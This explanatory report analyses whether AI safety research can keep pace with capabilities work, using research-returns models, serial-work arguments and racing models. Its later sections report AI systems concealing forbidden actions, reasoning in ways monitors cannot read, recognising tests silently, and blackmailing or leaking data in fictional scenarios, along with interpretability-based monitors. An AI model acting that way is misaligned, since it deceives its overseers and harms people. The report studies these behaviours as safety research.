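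In a simple model, a value above 1 means that AI systems doing all of their own software research would make faster and faster progress without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses such evidence to argue that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI is more cautious because the estimates above 1 are not statistically significant and progress may also need computing power for experiments. If Forethought is right, the capabilities field could speed up its own work considerably once it automates research.

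For human researchers, a λ between 0.4 and 0.75 is a reasonable working range. The lower end is close to the chess estimate, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the upper end to project technological progress. The true figure could be below this range, since the pooled average is 0.2.

### What a larger field gains

A field 100 times larger produces 100 times as much research if λ is 1, about 32 times as much if λ is 0.75, and 10 times as much if λ is 0.5. The table gives the same calculation for a field 20 times larger and shows how much output a field of any size gains by hiring.

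| λ | Output of a field 100 times larger | Output of a field 20 times larger | Gain from doubling staff | Staff increase needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 20 times | 100% | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 9.5 times | 68% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 4.5 times | 41% | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 15% | 32 times |

The comparison assumes that the two fields would progress equally fast if they were the same size. If so, and if λ is between 0.4 and 0.75, a capabilities field with 10 to 30 times as many researchers produces roughly 2.5 to 13 times as much output. Diminishing returns also reduce the effect of the safety field's slower growth. If the ratio of researchers grows by a factor of 1.7 over five years, the ratio of output grows by a factor of only 1.3 when λ is 0.5.

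This is less comforting for the safety field than it looks, because the same exponent also reduces what the field gains by hiring. In the harder version of the hypothetical race, the safety field's 1,000 researchers needed 15 years and the capabilities field needed 10. If the safety field doubles its staff at the start, it finishes in 7.5 years when λ is 1 and 8.9 years when λ is 0.75, ahead of the capabilities field in both cases. When λ is 0.5, it takes 10.6 years and narrowly loses.

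Shrinking the capabilities field has the same limitation. If half its researchers left, the dangerous system would take 20 years to build instead of ten if λ is 1, but only 14.1 years if λ is 0.5. A safety field of 1,000 people would still not finish in time in the second case. With λ at 0.5, the safety field finishes first only if both changes happen.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sketches a more extreme case, in which millions of researchers as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one such researcher would. Under this rule, 20,000 people would produce only 1.4 times as much as 1,000, so headcount would make little difference to either field's output. Yudkowsky offered this as one of several scenarios rather than a forecast.

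The two fields may also have different values of λ. Rival companies have to rediscover one another's secret capabilities results, while safety researchers more often publish theirs. Safety research should therefore have less accidental duplication and perhaps a higher λ. But the advantage may be slight, because many safety researchers work in small, separate groups, while each large company can coordinate its own researchers.

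### How much time more people can save

The production function implausibly implies that, as long as λ is above zero, a large enough field can finish any project in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

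A formula adapted from computer architecture, Amdahl's law, allows for such steps:

time to finish = s + p/N

Here s is the number of years of work that people must do in sequence, p is the number of person-years of work that they can divide among themselves, and N is the number of people. Suppose a safe plan needs four years of sequential work and 6,000 person-years of work that can be divided (both numbers are invented).

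| People | Years to finish | Years saved by the latest doubling | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 14.0 | – | 0.71 |
| 1,200 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| 2,400 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 4,800 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 9,600 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

Adding one researcher to a field of 600 brings the finishing date forward by about six days, while adding one to a field of 9,600 brings it forward by about half an hour. With 1,500 people, the parallelizable work takes four years, the same as the serial work, so even unlimited further hiring can at most halve the total time. If someone were going to build a dangerous system in three years, no number of new researchers could finish this plan in time, because the serial work alone takes four.

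The last column gives the percentage by which the field speeds up for each 1% increase in staff, which is what λ measures. In the production function this number is constant, but here it falls as the field grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a similar pattern for a fast-growing population of AI researchers, which might do the most easily divided tasks first and leave the less divisible ones. An estimate of λ from a field of 1,000 people could therefore be much too high for a field of 100,000.

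Amdahl's law also applies to tools that speed up only part of the work. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that making 40% of a project 90 times faster makes the whole project only about 65% faster, since the other 60% takes as long as before. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, likewise treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of three factors that determine how much AI accelerates a field, along with the share of research tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

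Serial time can be shortened to some extent. Better simulators or faster chips can speed up an experiment, and a large field can try several approaches at once instead of waiting for one to fail. But new tools take time to develop, and trying more approaches does not make any single approach faster. Some researchers argue that s is larger for safety work than for capabilities work, which would make extra researchers less useful to safety, the smaller field.

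### Research by very many AI copies

Serial limits matter most when the number of researchers grows very quickly. This could happen if AI systems did the research, because a company could then add researchers by running more copies of a model. Trammell, who heads the economics team at Epoch AI, argues that standard growth models are poorly suited to this case, because in them doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

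In Trammell's model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. Trammell calls this parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents, as an example. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model but can coordinate only 50,000 of them usefully (again, invented numbers). Running a second million would not increase useful research effort, but improving coordination would.

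The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researcher copies, it doesn't limit progress, and the standard models still hold. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who write still better software. If the returns to research are high enough, progress can accelerate explosively.

The limit is soft if parallelization technology improves more slowly than the number of copies grows, but faster than the technological frontier advances. Progress still accelerates explosively, but more slowly because the company cannot make full use of its additional copies.

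Under a hard limit, parallelization technology improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may still raise the growth rate, but it does not make growth accelerate indefinitely, no matter how many copies the company runs.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect some limit. Training runs and other experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making any of them shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Copies of a model can do this more easily because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr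 did.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a version of Jones's equation to distinguish making AI researchers more capable from reducing the compute each one needs to run. On a fixed stock of chips, only the second increases their number, and in this model a fixed number of automated researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

These limits would apply to AI systems doing either kind of research. They are not evidence that today's safety field is too large to use more people. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, and a field of one or two thousand people is small by the standards of other sciences. Trammell also does not claim that the limits will prevent an explosion in AI progress. Researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves.

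### What the equation leaves out

The basic equation counts every researcher equally. Jones (2002) explicitly assumed that scientists and engineers in five rich countries were equally good, and no better in 1993 than in 1950. If researchers in a small field are on average twice as productive as those in a field 20 times larger, the effective ratio is ten to one. It is unknown whether safety or capabilities researchers are more productive on average, or by how much. If the best candidates join a field first, later recruits add less to its output, even when nobody duplicates anyone's work.

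A constant λ poorly captures the time and effort that coordination takes. A team of ten people has 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a team of 100 has 4,950. The equation also implies that an additional researcher always increases output as long as λ is above zero, but in practice a newcomer can reduce output for a while by taking up an experienced colleague's time. This is a particular concern in the safety field, which is short of supervisors.

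Computing power may be the most important omission. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) studied two computer-vision tasks and found that AI research depended considerably more on capital, such as computing equipment, than traditional research did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also notes that labor is only part of the research process. Suppose research effort depends equally on people and computing power, so that doubling both doubles effort but doubling only one raises it by 41%. With λ at 0.75, a field that doubled its staff but not its computing power would increase its output by 30%, instead of the 68% it would gain by doubling both. If safety researchers have much less computing power each, comparing the number of people in the two fields could give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between them.

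### Why λ for safety research is unknown

Nobody has a good estimate of λ for safety research. Even for frontier AI development, where companies can at least measure their models' performance, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says good estimates of the returns to research are difficult to obtain.

The main obstacle is that safety research has no agreed measure of output. Chess programmers have ratings and economists have productivity statistics, but safety researchers have no comparable number for how much of a safe plan exists. A count of papers would hide the duplication that λ is meant to measure, because two groups that publish the same discovery produce two papers but only one advance. It would also give a small improvement to a popular method the same weight as a proof that the method fails, although the proof might save other researchers years of work.

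The number of people is also uncertain, as the conflicting counts of OpenAI's safety staff showed. Erdil and colleagues warn that choosing a narrow or a broad measure of research input can greatly change the estimated growth of a young field.

Better counts alone would not be enough to estimate λ, because the record is short and the field has grown fairly steadily. If knowledge about safety had risen as closely in step with headcount as productivity did with research effort in the US data, ten annual observations would provide about as much information for estimating λ separately as half an observation. People also tend to join a field when it looks promising. If a year of rapid progress followed a hiring boom, the new people may have caused the progress, or they may have joined because they saw it starting.

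The answer may also depend on which problems newcomers choose. Interpretability is a much more crowded topic than AI control, so the next person to work on it is probably more likely to repeat someone else's work. The field could raise its λ by directing people to neglected problems, if it has enough supervisors who understand them.

An experiment could avoid some of these difficulties. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate work. A similar experiment on safety research would need a problem with a clear score, but many of the hardest safety problems, such as showing that a model has no hidden goals, do not have one.

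## Whether safety work needs more years in sequence

If a safe plan needs more work done in sequence than a dangerous system does, the safety field could lose the race however many people it recruits. A boom that enlarges both fields would then make losing more likely. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that safety probably does need more sequential work, and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument in 2022 and 2023. Other alignment researchers, notably Paul Christiano, disagree.

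### Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's reply

Yudkowsky expected safety work to be hard to split among people working in parallel because its insights would build on one another. He thought the safety field was most likely to fail by running out of time for this long sequence of theoretical work. In his view, an unfriendly AI did not require such a sequence because its builders could assemble it from many pieces developed separately.

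Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe plan needs ten years of serial work plus five years of work that can be divided among the present staff. A dangerous system needs two years of serial work plus 16 years of divisible work. The safety field finishes in 15 years, three years before the capabilities field. If economic growth had instead given both fields twice the staff from the start, the divisible work would take half as long, but the serial work would take the same time. The plan would be ready in 12.5 years and the dangerous system in ten, so the safety field would finish too late.

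One critic replied that the argument needed five separate claims, gave each at most an even chance, and put the probability of all five below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make a simple argument look improbable by splitting it into enough conditions, and that the same method would have ruled out the moon landing. He put the odds at 5:1 to 10:1 that the long-term future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, and at 10:1 or better that, if so, economic growth would matter through its effect on AI work. He gave only 2:1 to 4:1 that the problems in building friendly AI depend more on insight and are harder to divide among researchers than those in the many cobbled-together designs that might produce an unfriendly one.

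Multiplying these odds, which come from the person who proposed the argument, gives the whole argument a 51 to 66% chance of being right. The claim about dividing the work, which Yudkowsky called the main weak point, has a 67 to 80% chance on its own.

The critic also compared the argument to worrying that, if more engineers are hired to work on a dam, one of them will stumble on a way to build it before they understand it. Nobody worries about this, even though engineers should understand a dam before they build it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the same profession designs dams and makes them safe. In AI, mostly different people do the two jobs, so growth can help one group more than the other.

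The researcher Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect. If the population stays the same, economic growth means that each person gets more done, for example because a self-driving car frees the hours spent in traffic. One researcher can then do in a single career what would otherwise have taken several people, each of whom would have had to learn the subject from the start. This makes research less parallel, which should help whichever field's work is harder to divide among people.

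In the invented example, doubling everyone's speed cuts the safe plan from 15 years to 7.5 and the dangerous system from 18 to nine, so the safety field still finishes first. Growth therefore does the harm Yudkowsky feared only to the extent that it adds researchers instead of making each one faster. The AI boom has added researchers. Grace also acknowledged that growth might speed up most activities without speeding up people's thinking. Saving time on other activities, such as commuting, does little for a problem that someone has to think about for years.

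### Soares's 25-year minimum

Soares was responding to researchers who said that their work advanced capabilities somewhat but alignment more. In his toy model, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that each take one person five years, and different people can do these pieces at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 person-years each, none of which can be finished in less than 25 years.

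Forty people can complete the program in 25 years if four of them work on the long pieces and the other 36 each complete five of the 180 short ones. Twenty people would take 50 years. Ten thousand people would still take 25, because they would finish the short pieces in five years but the four people on the long pieces would need another 20.

Now suppose a dangerous system is 26 years away, which leaves the safety field one year to spare. A project that completes all 900 person-years of divisible work but brings the dangerous system two years closer would cause the field to miss the deadline. The divisible work would have been ready in time anyway, and the serial work would now finish a year late. Soares thought that most people who justified capabilities work at the large AI companies with this kind of tradeoff were doing more harm than good.

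The result is so stark because the deadline is so close to the serial minimum. Losing two years would not matter if the deadline were 40 years away, because the safety field would still have enough time, or if it were 20 years away, because the field would fail anyway. Nobody knows the deadline, so a fairer calculation uses a range of possible dates. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point between 10 and 50 years from now, the safety field has a 62.5% chance of getting the 25 years it needs. Bringing every possible deadline forward by two years lowers this to 57.5%. Five percentage points is still a large reduction for one project to cause, but few projects move the deadline by nearly two years.

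Soares's 25-year figure, which he considered optimistic, is an estimate based on his reading of the history of mathematics and physics. In that history, fields often build up around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts but not attached to them, finds better ones. His examples of work that needed somebody to withdraw and think for years are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. If alignment needs three such generational changes in its concepts, he argued, no amount of money or talent will fit them into five years.

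Several readers objected that these examples all come from theory, and that engineering often speeds up enormously when a country puts people and money into it, as in wartime. One of Soares's defenders agreed but said alignment had not reached that stage, because nobody yet knew how to do it even in principle. The defender added that many engineers could help build a workable framework once someone had invented it.

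Another reader questioned whether success requires a complete theory. Researchers might instead develop a craft of alignment that is good enough for systems of about human ability, then use those systems to help align the next ones. The reader called the point at which safety methods stay ahead of capabilities in this way "alignment escape velocity". This approach would replace one 25-year sequence of work with many short ones, although each would have to finish before developers built the next system. Most of the field now works on plans closer to this than to a complete theory, so the case that safety work needs very many years in sequence is weaker than it was.

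### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

In 2023 Soares added a reason to expect little from hiring. He said that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that making a team four times larger does not cut the time it needs to about a quarter. Each new person with the vision to lead research starts in a new direction. By his account, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programs did not help each other, and adding John Wentworth, Adam Shimi or Vanessa Kosoy, who each had a separate approach, did not speed up the others. Assistants and collaborators might double one such leader's speed, but not increase it much further. Soares had tried and failed several times to get leading researchers to pursue one direction together.

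Hardly any research meets this standard, which requires a λ of 1. One reader pointed out that designing faster chips and building web applications do not scale perfectly either. Safety research would be unusual only if its λ were close to zero, which is roughly what Soares described.

Soares illustrated the problem with a model in which every leader's approach works after 30 years. The first success then comes 30 years after the first leader started, however many others join. A reader replied that research times are random. If each approach takes 30 years on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, the first of *n* independent approaches succeeds after an average of 30/*n* years, the same as if the leaders had divided the work among themselves.

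That reply relies on an exponential distribution, which is too strong an assumption because it makes a researcher as likely to succeed in the first week as in any week of the tenth year. Another reader agreed that trying many approaches helps but noted that each may need a minimum time to succeed. If that minimum is *m* years and the random part averages *r* years, the first success among *n* parallel approaches comes after *m* + *r*/*n* years on average. The table keeps the average for a single approach at 30 years and changes only the minimum.

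| Independent approaches | Years to first success, no minimum | With a 10-year minimum | With a 25-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| 10 | 3 | 12 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 25.1 |

So researchers who don't share their work can still produce the plan many years sooner, if the shortest route to it is short. Formally, this is the same trade-off as in Amdahl's law, but with separate attempts instead of divided labor.

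Most approaches will probably never work, which strengthens the case for trying many. One reader proposed founding a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and assumed that about 1% would succeed. If each team's success were independent of the others', ten teams would have a 10% chance of at least one success and 100 teams a 63% chance. As long as the overall chance is small, doubling the number of teams almost doubles it.

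Something similar applies to the quality of the best result. A reader simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few outcomes are far larger than the rest, and found that the expected best value rose roughly in proportion to the number of draws. How fast it rises depends on how heavy the tail is. If the chance of exceeding a value *x* falls as 1/*x*^α, with α above 1, the expected best of *n* draws grows as *n*^(1/α). Ten times as many draws then make the expected best result about eight times larger when α is 1.1, but only about three times larger when α is 2. With a bell curve, going from 10 draws to 100 raises the expected best result only from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above average.

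These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent, but safety researchers read the same papers, test the same few models and often share assumptions about what advanced AI will look like. If a hundred teams rely on the same false assumption, they will all fail. The argument for making many attempts therefore also supports funding unfamiliar ideas, including some that established researchers dislike.

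Safety researchers' failure to build on each other's work may also have been particular to a small and unusual community. One reader blamed its culture, arguing that academic journals make researchers build on earlier work while online forums reward new ideas. Another estimated from experience in academia that two competent researchers interested in the same topic have only a 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking alike enough, and getting on well enough, to make each other more productive. At those odds, a group of ten people would most likely have no good matches, while a group of 600, with almost 180,000 possible pairs, would have 180 to 900 if those people could find one another.

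There is some evidence that research directions converge. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano described two approaches that OpenAI was studying. In debate, AI systems argue with each other and a person judges which is right. In amplification, a person uses AI assistants to answer questions too hard to answer alone, and developers train a new system on the results. Christiano said that researchers who had started from opposite sides were by then running similar experiments, and that the gap between long-term safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind was shrinking. He added that the field was still nowhere close to a normal academic subject with agreed methods.

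Safety researchers now also work in larger groups. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), on translating a model's internal activity into text, has twenty authors. Soares might call this work incremental, since his claim was about people who open up new directions. But if a safe plan consists largely of methods like these, whether ordinary teams can cooperate matters more than whether five visionaries can.

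### Christiano's view, and when useful work can start

Wiblin asked Christiano whether it would be good or bad if all AI progress, safety and capabilities alike, went 20% faster. Christiano answered that it "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective", because everything would mostly happen sooner. He thought people could argue about side effects, such as how much computing hardware exists or what politics looks like when powerful systems arrive, but he expected the net effect to be small. He thought faster progress looked reasonably good for people alive over the next century.

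If a speed-up reaches every part of safety research, Christiano is right for the same reason as Grace. Soares objects that it does not reach the work that must be done in sequence. Christiano did acknowledge a version of this problem. He imagined a machine-learning field with twice as many people, half of whom cared about the long term, and thought it a good trade, but he named less time to think about alignment as the main drawback.

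The two men also disagree about how much theory safety requires. Christiano said he had once believed that an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had since come to think it was enough for a system to respect people's short-term preferences well, so that they stay informed and in control and can correct mistakes later. Such a plan has fewer deep problems that must be solved one after another.

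Researchers also disagree about which years matter most. Christiano was most concerned about the period that begins when alignment problems are obvious and AI can help solve them, and ends when leaving them unsolved would be catastrophic. On this view, faster progress now might help, because later progress should be steadier if developers are already using the available computing power well. If they instead hold back and then invest suddenly once AI can replace a lot of human labor, this period could be very short.

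Some researchers go further and argue that most useful safety work cannot start until the relevant systems exist. One of Soares's readers gave an example from interpretability, where small image networks trained on handwritten digits learn features that people cannot make sense of, while larger ones trained on photographs learn features that people mostly can. Studying the smaller networks for another ten years would not have revealed this. Work on debate and amplification has also depended on which systems exist. The ideas existed by 2019, but Christiano said much of the past year's work had gone into building infrastructure and scaling up language models so that researchers could begin to see the phenomena they wanted to study.

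If the useful work starts only when such systems appear, losing two of the years before then does little harm. A capabilities advance would then be one of the steps that safety research must complete in sequence. But a late start does not shorten the remaining work. Soares expected a handful of calendar years at most between the first systems of general human-level ability and catastrophe, partly because rivals make the same discoveries at about the same time and companies fail to keep secrets. Money and famous scientists would arrive in that period and add a great many researcher-years, but they could not extend the period to a decade.

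Taken together, these views suggest that early acceleration is nearly harmless if most safety work has to wait for advanced systems and can then be split among many researchers. It is very harmful if researchers could be making progress today on problems that take many years of sequential work. The worst case is that the work can't start until late and must then be done in a long sequence, in which case only lengthening the final period would help.

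### Which steps really have to wait

Soares's rule of thumb is that work is easy to divide among researchers when it is close to observing how present systems behave, but not when it needs the right concepts. A thousand people can look for inputs that make a model misbehave, mostly without waiting for one another. He thought many researchers might study the first artificial mind in a similar way, although he doubted that this would be enough. Developing a theory of what makes a system pursue one goal rather than another is very hard to divide, because researchers do not yet know how to state the question.

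Much safety work includes some steps that must be done in sequence and others that can be done in parallel. In interpretability, researchers first have to find a good way to break a network into parts, which may take several attempts that build on one another. After that, many people or programs can apply the method to different parts of the network at once. Researchers also have to wait for each new model to find out whether a method that worked on the last one still works. Adding staff cannot shorten that wait, though faster capabilities progress can.

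People can speed up serial work without dividing it. Participants in one online discussion suggested giving theorists tutors on call for unfamiliar mathematics, assistants to track down references, and help with cooking and mowing the lawn. Such help would do deliberately what Grace expected economic growth to do. AI tools might speed up the work much more. In 2026, a large team of AI agents solved a famous problem in mathematics within days, which makes Soares's comparison with the pace of human mathematicians less reliable.

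Capabilities research also has serial steps. A company has to obtain chips, then build a data center, then spend months training a large model. Christiano described hardware as a capital-intensive industry in which it would be hard to double investment. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought serial steps limited progress in chips more clearly than they limited safety research, because the chip industry had plenty of money and had probably already bought all the speed it could.

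Whether these steps are long enough to help the safety field depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. Wiblin cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. In 2019 Christiano thought developers might manage another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase, but not at that pace, and he was unsure whether scaling up existing methods would be enough to produce human-level AI. If scaling is enough, the capabilities field mainly has to wait for construction and training, which developers can plan for. If not, capabilities researchers also need new insights, and they too must work through a sequence of steps of unknown length.

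Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if dangerous systems come mostly from scaling and assembly and safe ones need deep theory. The first condition has become more plausible since 2013, because developers have made much of their progress by training larger models, but the second has become less plausible, because safety researchers have adopted more modest aims. It is reasonable to think that safety work needs more years in sequence than capabilities work, but the evidence does not justify much more confidence than Yudkowsky's own odds of 2:1.

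### A research team with an 18-month horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team used to pursue the kind of research that a short deadline would hurt most. Its main long-term program was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). In December 2026 the team announced that over the past year it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

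Part of the reason was urgency. Newer models can reason more without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful to monitor. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at such unwritten reasoning than Anthropic's earlier models, and that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed people who could work out why.

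The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 is an example of the newer work. One copy of a language model turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the text has to carry information about what the network was computing. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was in a test but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful explanation, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

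According to Lindsey, by December Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team did not think them reliable enough to be the main defense. This work reached practical use quickly compared with a complete theory of neural networks, which may take decades to develop or never be developed.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which its members published in December 2025, described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems on the path to safe advanced AI. So two of the leading groups in the most popular area of safety research now aim for results sooner.

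A deadline was probably not the only cause. Lindsey also wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and a team might leave a stalled program even if it had 50 years. But a group that wants results by the middle of 2028 has little reason to start anything that needs ten years. These decisions bring a safe plan closer if good monitoring is enough for one, but if the plan depends on a deep theory of how networks work, they leave fewer people working on the slowest part.

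### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would come from the history of safety methods that developers use. For each method, a historian could trace the earlier results it depended on, measure how long each step took, and assess whether more people would have shortened it. Doing the same for major advances in capabilities would show which field has longer chains of dependent results. A reader of Soares's 2023 argument asked for a similar study of important discoveries in general, but was unsure how to choose them fairly.

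Another test is whether important results are arriving much faster now that the number of safety papers has grown rapidly since 2023. If they are, the work can probably be divided among many researchers. If results are still arriving at the old pace, Soares is more likely to be right. But there is no agreed measure of safety progress, so each side can choose the results that support its view.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists some observations that would change Christiano's optimism about alignment: how institutions handle comparable problems, whether AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight, and how much alignment progress researchers make over the coming years. Evidence on deception has since begun to arrive, but it bears more on how hard alignment is than on how well the work can be divided among researchers, since a large team may still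 be able to solve a very hard problem.

People on both sides have so far relied mostly on analogies and personal impressions. One reader guessed that demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature and that alignment was 10 to 15 years old, which would leave 15 to 30 years, but offered no data. Another asked Soares whether anyone had estimated what fraction of the research needed for alignment is serial, and received no reply.

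## Incentives, feedback and spillovers between the two fields

Even if the safety field had as many people as the capabilities field and its work needed no more years of sequential research, capabilities research would still be easier because of differences in money, feedback and adoption.

### Revenue, test scores and adoption

A company that makes its model better at programming can charge for the improvement as soon as it releases the model. If the company makes future models less likely to turn against their developers, it has little new to sell, and its rivals benefit as much as it does from any disaster this prevents. Revenue from capabilities therefore pays for more capabilities research, while much of the safety field outside the companies depends on donors and governments.

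Safety tests are easier to pass for the wrong reasons than capability tests that check whether a program runs or an answer is correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety tests on up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models compared, but on R-Judge it labeled only 4% of the harmless records as safe.

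*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), another safety test, gave perfect scores to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because filters had blocked every prompt before it reached the models. Such filters protect the public, but researchers could not learn from the scores how the models themselves would have behaved.

Adoption is also harder for safety, because one developer is enough to create the danger, but every developer able to build a dangerous system has to use a safe plan. If five developers reach that level, and each independently has a 90% chance of using the plan by then, the chance that all five use it is 59%. With ten developers, it is 35%. The real chance may be higher, because a law or a shared industry standard could lead them all to adopt the plan.

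Developers' safety results already vary widely. Among the models that *AIR-BENCH Live* scored on their own behavior, results ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Models with similar knowledge-test scores differed in safety by developer, which suggests that some companies are not using methods or making efforts that others already are.

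### How competition cuts safety effort

Developers may know how to be careful and still choose not to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

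Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s·e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds a risk ε of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

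*s* = μ / (*e·n*)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, adding teams lowers safety, because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the expected harm from its own carelessness.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, meaning the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much in the race as abandoning all precautions.

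| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When teams can see one another's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead. More competitors also raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner. With μ at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

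The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a commenter objected that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. That would put a lower limit on *s*, but only for precautions against failures that also spoil the product.

Competition can reduce safety research as well as precautions. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models then stays at the frontier for half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to study and work with it. They will have made less progress by the time developers reach any given level of capability. A race also makes existing safety work less useful, because much of it consists of tests for dangerous capabilities or hidden goals, and a bad result does not help if a company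 feels unable to stop.

This argument assumes that the race does not speed up safety research too. If the race doubled safety budgets, and researchers could divide all the work among themselves, they might make as much progress with each generation as before. The paper predicts that competition will instead draw people and AI systems away from safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much competition speeds up development. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for capabilities research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The chance of a catastrophe each month, if none has happened yet, rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge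 accumulates. A catastrophe at one company destroys what all of them stand to gain, but a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, κ is how strongly finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The first term contains *N* because each company counts only its own share of the hazard. The second term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With three companies and Gan's other numbers, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If the companies chose one speed together, the threshold would be 0.25%.

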